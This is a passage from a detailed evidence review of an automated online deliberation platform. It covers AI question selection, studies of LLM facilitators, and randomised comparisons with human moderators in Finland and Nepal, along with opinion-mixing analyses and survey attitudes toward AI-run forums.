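A score below 1 passes, and lower is better. In one session of a 2023 US event on democratic reform, moderators chose 8 of 57 questions, so a group of about 7 people deserved one of the 8 places. The largest dissatisfied group had 6 members, which gives a score of 0.84. With the best possible selection, the largest dissatisfied group would have had 3 members, for a score of 0.42.

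De and colleagues applied the test to 12 sessions from three events. They compared the moderators' choices with random selection and with an integer program, an optimisation method that searches for the original questions with the lowest score. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write new questions to summarise the submissions. They ran it 100 times per session and recorded the average and best scores. The averages across sessions below are calculated from their published results.

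| Method | Average score | Sessions with a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, average of 100 | 1.25 | 0 of 12 |
| Moderators | 1.10 | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, average of 100 | 0.82 | 9 of 12 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 | 0.44 | 12 of 12 |
| Integer program | 0.37 | 12 of 12 |

The integer program beats the moderators partly because it minimises the same score the researchers use to judge it. Picking the best of 100 GPT-4o attempts has the same advantage. GPT-4o's average score is a fairer comparison, and it beat the moderators' score in 10 of the 12 sessions, though in two of those the difference was under 0.02.

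The test may also be unfair to the moderators. In five sessions, the moderators combined very similar questions and asked the panel them together, but the researchers counted only one question from each set at a time and averaged the results. The moderators' two worst scores, 1.68 and 2.23, come from these sessions. Moderators may also have considered things that the score doesn't measure, such as whether an expert could give a useful answer. For example, the integer program chose the question "How can we change the system to benefit all Americans in their voting right?" It may resemble many others, but an expert would struggle to answer it usefully.

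Similarity of wording is an uncertain guide to what people want. De and colleagues tested the similarity score on pairs of questions from Quora, and a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with different meanings about 87% of the time. They did not ask participants whether the chosen questions satisfied them, which they list as future research. People who submitted no question don't count toward the score.

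The platform has offered this tool to organisers since April 2025. They can choose original questions or AI-written ones, see which submissions are similar to each, and have a selection ready within minutes. Participants can then go straight from their rooms to the expert panel, so they are less likely to leave during a break.

### More active AI facilitators

During a discussion, the designers keep AI in the background, and the platform does not even summarise what people have said.

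At Google DeepMind, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested a much more active approach in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. In the larger of their two studies, 675 people in groups of three had five-minute text chats about dividing a donation between charities, with real money at stake. Each group had one round without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the discussion and one with an AI that stepped in when it detected problems such as low engagement or hasty agreement.

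Participants preferred the AI facilitators, and many said these made the discussion more inclusive. But messages were not spread more evenly among participants. The variance within groups was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising AI and 2.14 with the other AI, differences well within the margin of error. People also wrote slightly less with AI, 14 messages per round instead of 15. Agreement did not rise significantly, though it was already high without AI.

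The AI facilitators also appeared to influence the decisions. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received a share of the money that was 5.5 percentage points lower with the more interventionist AI and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Judging by the transcripts, the facilitators seem to have given unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory and covered nine charities, so the exact figures need replication. But a similar effect would be a serious problem in a Deliberative Poll, where the main result is the change in participants' opinions.

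Short text chats between three people differ greatly from an hour of video discussion, and active facilitators have done better on other tasks. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best job candidate from information divided among the members. An AI that summarised, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement raised the share of correct group decisions from 33% to 57%, although members' word counts remained about as unequal. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, an experiment with 1,475 people, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) found that an AI facilitator raised the engagement of the least active members but did not significantly improve the final decision. Unlike a Deliberative Poll, both tasks had a best answer that groups could find by pooling facts.

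## Comparisons with human moderators and with no discussion, 2021 to 2026

In November 2023, researchers in Finland randomly assigned participants to the platform or to a human moderator. This was a stronger test of parity than the Japanese comparison, which looked at different people at events years apart.

The event, called the Citizens' Parliament, was a Deliberative Poll on four citizens' initiatives, each with the 50,000 signatures needed to reach the Finnish parliament. One would permit a trial of supervised rooms for drug users, another would legalise cannabis, and two would lower taxes on fuel and diesel vehicles. In the official report, Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, describe how the organisers invited 30,000 randomly chosen people and drew participants from the 2,333 who volunteered.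 The 671 who took part met in three formats:

- 237 people used the platform.
- 234 people met on Zoom with a human moderator.
- 200 people met face to face with a human moderator, in a Helsinki hotel.

Everyone spent one weekend in groups of about ten, with the same briefing materials and a chance to question experts. The same 20-plus moderators worked on Zoom and in the hotel. They were told to step in only if the discussion dried up, someone dominated or stayed silent, or someone was disrespectful. The platform's speaking nudges were working at the time, so the trial tested the complete automated moderator.

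Kimmo Grönlund of Åbo Akademi University and Kaisa Herne of Tampere University led the project, which makes it more independent than the designers' own studies. It was not fully independent, because Fishkin and Siu also worked on it. Both are co-authors of an early conference abstract about the trial, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*

### Opinions and knowledge in Finland

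Participants rated their agreement with each initiative from 0 to 10 before and after the event. They also answered knowledge questions, scored from 0 (all wrong) to 1 (all right). Maija Jäske, one of the researchers, presented the averages in slides for a working group on democracy before the statistical analysis was finished (Jäske (2024), in *Demokratiateemaryhmä 24.1.2024*).

| Measure | Platform | Zoom, human moderator | Face to face, human moderator |
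|---|---|---|---|
| Allow drug consumption rooms | 5.5 to 6.2 (+0.7) | 5.4 to 5.9 (+0.5) | 5.7 to 6.7 (+1.0) |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 to 5.4 (+1.3) | 4.0 to 5.0 (+1.0) | 4.1 to 5.6 (+1.5) |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 to 7.1 (−0.4) | 7.3 to 5.9 (−1.4) | 7.0 to 5.2 (−1.8) |
| Abolish the diesel vehicle tax | 6.2 to 5.5 (−0.7) | 6.2 to 5.0 (−1.2) | 6.0 to 4.2 (−1.8) |
| Knowledge score | 0.31 to 0.51 (+0.20) | 0.32 to 0.58 (+0.26) | 0.30 to 0.54 (+0.24) |

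In a later conference abstract, *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund report that people learned and opinions moved in the same direction in all three formats. They call the differences in degree "slight" and conclude that the mode of deliberation did not affect the outcomes.

The averages support the first part of this claim better than the second. On each initiative, average opinion moved in the same direction in all three formats, and on the two drug initiatives it moved slightly more on the platform than on Zoom. But on fuel prices, support fell by 1.4 points on Zoom, 1.8 face to face and only 0.4 on the platform. Jäske identified the platform groups as the exception to this fall. Averaged over the four initiatives, opinion moved by about 0.8 points on the platform, 1.0 on Zoom and 1.5 face to face.

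A larger change in opinion is not necessarily better, since nobody knows how far opinion should move. But the poll's estimate of informed opinion on fuel prices depended on the format. Parliament would have seen clear support in the platform groups' results (7.1) and an almost neutral public in the hotel groups' results (5.2). Differences between the groups before the event explain only half a point of that gap.

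Jäske describes fuel taxation as technical and therefore difficult to discuss, while the drug questions were easier. Perhaps a human moderator helps a group through a difficult subject, or people need more than 45 seconds at a time to explain a tax. The trial's results are consistent with either explanation. The two tax initiatives also provide little more than one example of a difficult topic, because they overlapped so much that the organisers gave them a joint expert session.

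### No detected difference and equivalence

Lindell and colleagues had hypothesized that opinion change and learning would be equal across the three formats. An ordinary significance test is badly suited to confirming such a hypothesis. It measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and data from a small or noisy study can easily be unsurprising even when a difference exists.

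To show that two formats are equivalent, researchers first choose the largest difference they would tolerate, such as half a point on the 0-to-10 scale. They can claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

The Finnish averages show how the two questions can have different answers. Jäske gives no standard deviations, but suppose that individual changes of opinion had one of 2.5 points. With about 235 people in each online format, the 95% interval would then extend roughly 0.45 points either side of the observed difference. The results for platform and Zoom would be:

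| Initiative | Difference in opinion change | Approximate 95% interval | Significant? | Within half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption rooms | 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.65 | No | Not established |
| Fuel prices | 1.0 | 0.55 to 1.45 | Yes | No |

For drug consumption rooms, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the true difference could still be larger than the tolerated half point. For fuel prices, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, even with a standard deviation of 3 and some allowance for people in the same room influencing one another.

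The British innovation charity Nesta more carefully described a similar comparison, between online workshops on its own platform, Zeitgeist, and workshops held in person. Attitudes shifted by an average of 0.39 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the formats. Nesta acknowledged that this didn't prove the formats identical, but pointed out that the experiment had been sensitive enough to detect a half-point gap in enjoyment (8.75 out of 10 online and 9.26 in person). This gives readers some idea of how large a difference the experiment could have missed.

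### Being heard by an automated moderator

The Finnish participants' ratings of the discussion are less favourable to the platform than the changes in opinion. More than 90% of all participants were satisfied with the event, but Jäske reports that satisfaction was highest face to face, second highest on Zoom and lowest on the platform. Platform participants also gave the lowest ratings for:

- feeling that they had played an important part
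- daring to say what they really thought
- being heard
- the even-handedness of the moderation
- how well others justified their opinions.

Jäske reports statistically significant differences in discussion quality between the formats, with smaller differences between Zoom and face-to-face discussion. She gives the order of the formats but not their averages, so the size of the platform's shortfall is unclear. Still, the randomised comparison suggests that satisfaction was lower on the platform, whereas the designers had first claimed parity on that measure, using the Japanese data.

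People found the software less even-handed than a person, even though its rules were identical for everyone. One possible reason is that a human moderator's efforts at fairness are visible. Jäske notes that the moderators had plenty of work encouraging quiet participants and restraining loud ones. The platform's individual nudges are private, so the rest of the room may never know that a silent member was encouraged to speak.

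The published results measure how equal the discussions felt to participants, who answered survey questions about whether they had enough turns and whether someone dominated. The researchers did not publish speaking times for the three formats, so the best available comparison with human moderators does not show whether the platform distributes speaking time more evenly.

The platform's list of events, published by Gelauff and colleagues, has 266 people assigned to Finnish rooms, 29 more than the 237 in the trial's results. If some of the 29 left early because they disliked the format, the ratings could be too favourable. Jäske says few people dropped out of the event as a whole, so the effect is probably small.

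Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund that helped pay for the event, published a summary titled *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*. In it, Herne called automated moderation "considerably less expensive" and a viable way to involve people. The evidence supports that judgement. An organiser who can't afford 20 trained moderators may reasonably accept somewhat lower ratings, but should know about them before choosing.

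### Moderator, software and setting

The difference between the platform and Zoom can't be attributed to the moderator alone, because people on the platform also had a visible queue, a countdown, arguments on the screen and votes on when to move on. Some may have missed the spontaneity of an ordinary video call, and the lower ratings could reflect the 45-second turns more than the absence of a human moderator.

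A cleaner trial would compare human and automated moderators in the same software. The platform already has settings that stop it from managing speakers and the agenda, so a human could take over those tasks while the screen, the arguments and the video stayed the same. A third group could keep the automated queue and also have a human moderator, which would show whether a person adds anything to the automated rules.

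The Zoom and hotel discussions are easier to compare because the same people moderated both, but they differed in more than the medium. Participants ate at the hotel and could stay overnight, so they could keep talking outside the sessions. Gelauff and colleagues say they have not managed to reproduce the contact people have over coffee and meals. Opinions changed more face to face, and some of that difference may have come from those breaks.

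### The Nepal trial

A second randomised trial, on agricultural policy, took place in Nepal in May 2025. According to Gelauff and colleagues, it compared discussion on the platform with discussion offline. The online participants could hear but not see one another, and the final part, in which each group normally writes questions for experts, had a different form. The University of Lausanne published the trial's technical report in 2026, before peer review, with Mirko Reul as first author and Gelauff as one of four co-authors.

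The platform lists 268 participants and a single 90-minute session, compared with almost six hours of scheduled discussion in Finland. A shorter discussion may change opinions less, which would make any difference between formats harder to detect.

Gelauff and colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in Nepal, despite greater technological challenges. They mean similar shifts in opinion, but their summary gives no effect sizes, intervals or speaking times. "Mostly" implies some difference between the platform and offline discussion, but they don't say on which measure or in which direction. The trial is encouraging evidence that the platform can work with a poor connection and no video, though it only weakly supports the claim that the platform matches offline discussion.

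The trial also took place in the year when a fault prevented nudges to speak from appearing on participants' screens. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but the online group's automated moderator was missing this feature.

If quiet participants did worse online, the missing nudges may partly explain why. The fault probably matters little for average opinions, because nudges had only a small effect on requests to speak. It matters more for conclusions about who spoke.

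### Climate policy with and without discussion

Other large studies compare people who deliberated on the platform with people who only answered surveys. They can test whether the whole event changes opinions, but not whether a human moderator would have done better or worse.

America in One Room: Climate and Energy, held in September 2021, compared people who deliberated with a control group who did not. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 962 people to deliberate in 104 small groups and 661 for the control group. Both groups answered almost the same questions in August and late September. The deliberators changed their opinions significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to reduce greenhouse gases in principle, and Democrats became more favourable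 to new nuclear power plants.

The control group helps rule out news events or repeated questioning as the cause of these changes. But its members received no briefing materials, met no experts and had no discussion, so the comparison measures only the combined effect of all these parts. The automated moderator could have contributed a lot to that effect, contributed nothing or even reduced it.

The two groups were also separate samples from the same survey panel, and the researchers weighted them to make them comparable. People willing to spend hours discussing climate policy may be more open to changing their minds than people who agree only to a questionnaire, and weighting by known characteristics can't fully correct for that. Gelauff and colleagues describe a neater design, used at a Norwegian event in 2022, in which everyone compared had agreed to deliberate. Two groups discussed different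 topics on the platform, and each served as the control for the other.

The organisers of the climate event also reported that participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in human-moderated projects had rated theirs. This again compares separate events, so the Finnish ratings deserve more weight. The main comparison with the control group concerned opinions and could not include speaking time, because the control group did not speak.

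### Opinion mixing in the Meta polls

Average opinion can stay the same while many individuals change their minds. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), including Goel and Munagala, looked for such changes in two polls run with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The analysis included 6,342 people from the 2022 metaverse forum and 1,529 from a 2023 poll on generative AI.

Goyal and colleagues define opinion mixing as a change in who supports a proposal more than whom. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), which compares every possible pair of people. Ignoring ties, the formula is:

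τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ total number of pairs

Suppose four people rate a proposal 1, 3, 7 and 9 before a discussion. There are six ways to pair them. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| What happens | Ratings afterwards | Change in variance | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up by one | 2, 4, 8, 10 | None | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 3, 4, 6, 7 | Falls by 75% | 1 |
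| The first two people swap ratings | 3, 1, 7, 9 | None | 0.67 |

In the last row, five pairs keep their order and one reverses, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6. A lower τ means more mixing. It is not possible to tell from the average or the variance that anyone has changed their mind.

People also change their answers when they just take a survey twice, so both polls had randomly assigned control groups that answered the surveys without deliberating. On 97% of the 71 opinion questions in 2022 and 93% of the 44 in 2023, τ was lower among people who deliberated than in the control group. If deliberation made no difference, τ should be lower among those who deliberated on only about half the questions. The questions aren't independent tests, because the same people answered all of them, but the pattern is too consistent to dismiss. The percentages don't measure how much deliberation increased mixing.

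The results for variance were less uniform. Variance consistently fell in the control groups, but with deliberation it fell on some questions and rose on others. Participants with more extreme views also moved towards the average slightly more often than their counterparts in the control groups. The control group is needed for this comparison because random answers would also tend to move towards the average. Someone who happens to answer 10, the top of the scale, the first time can only stay there or come down.

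Goyal and colleagues suggest that mixing may mean people engaged with the arguments instead of drifting together. That is plausible, but confusion or pressure from others in the room could also reorder opinions. Since neither poll had groups with human moderators, greater mixing can't show that the automated moderator produced better discussions. The comparison used only survey answers, not measurements of speaking time.

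The same paper does report a link between what participants said and how opinions changed in "Shaping Our Future", the 2021 event for young Americans. A language model rated 6,232 statements for their support of a proposal, their use of examples and their novelty. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal tended to move towards it, and this tendency was stronger when speakers gave examples. New information made no comparable difference. The link between voiced support and opinion change was almost as strong for people who did not speak on the topic.

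If this link is causal, unequal speaking time could affect a poll's result, since silent participants also move towards what they hear. Kim's analysis of the same event found no consistent movement towards the initial views of advantaged groups, so the effect need not favour them. There was no control group, and Goyal and colleagues describe their analysis as observational. A group might voice more support because it was already inclined to change its mind.

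### Who accepts an invitation from an AI-run forum

All these studies begin with people who agreed to take part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany to find out whether the use of AI might discourage people from agreeing (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or detecting disruption. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as the work of AI and the other three as the work of humans.

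People were less interested in taking part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. They were less deterred if they saw benefits in AI or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and more deterred if they worried about its risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", which does not follow the familiar lines of education or social background.

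A sample could therefore match the population by age, gender and education and still have too few people who distrust AI. This would matter most in a poll about AI policy, a frequent topic on the platform, because the missing people would hold distinctive views on the subject. Organisers could check by asking everyone they invite about their attitude to AI, then comparing those who accept with those who decline. The Finnish trial can't show this effect because people volunteered for the Citizens' Parliament as a whole before the draw assigned them to a format.

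The German respondents were judging hypothetical sessions, and people who say they are not interested may still take part, especially when organisers pay them. Many of the tasks also went well beyond what the platform does, since it does not check facts and relies mostly on fixed rules. But its organisers have described it as "AI-assisted", and an invitation that uses those words may deter people who would not be deterred by a plain description of a speaking queue and a timer.
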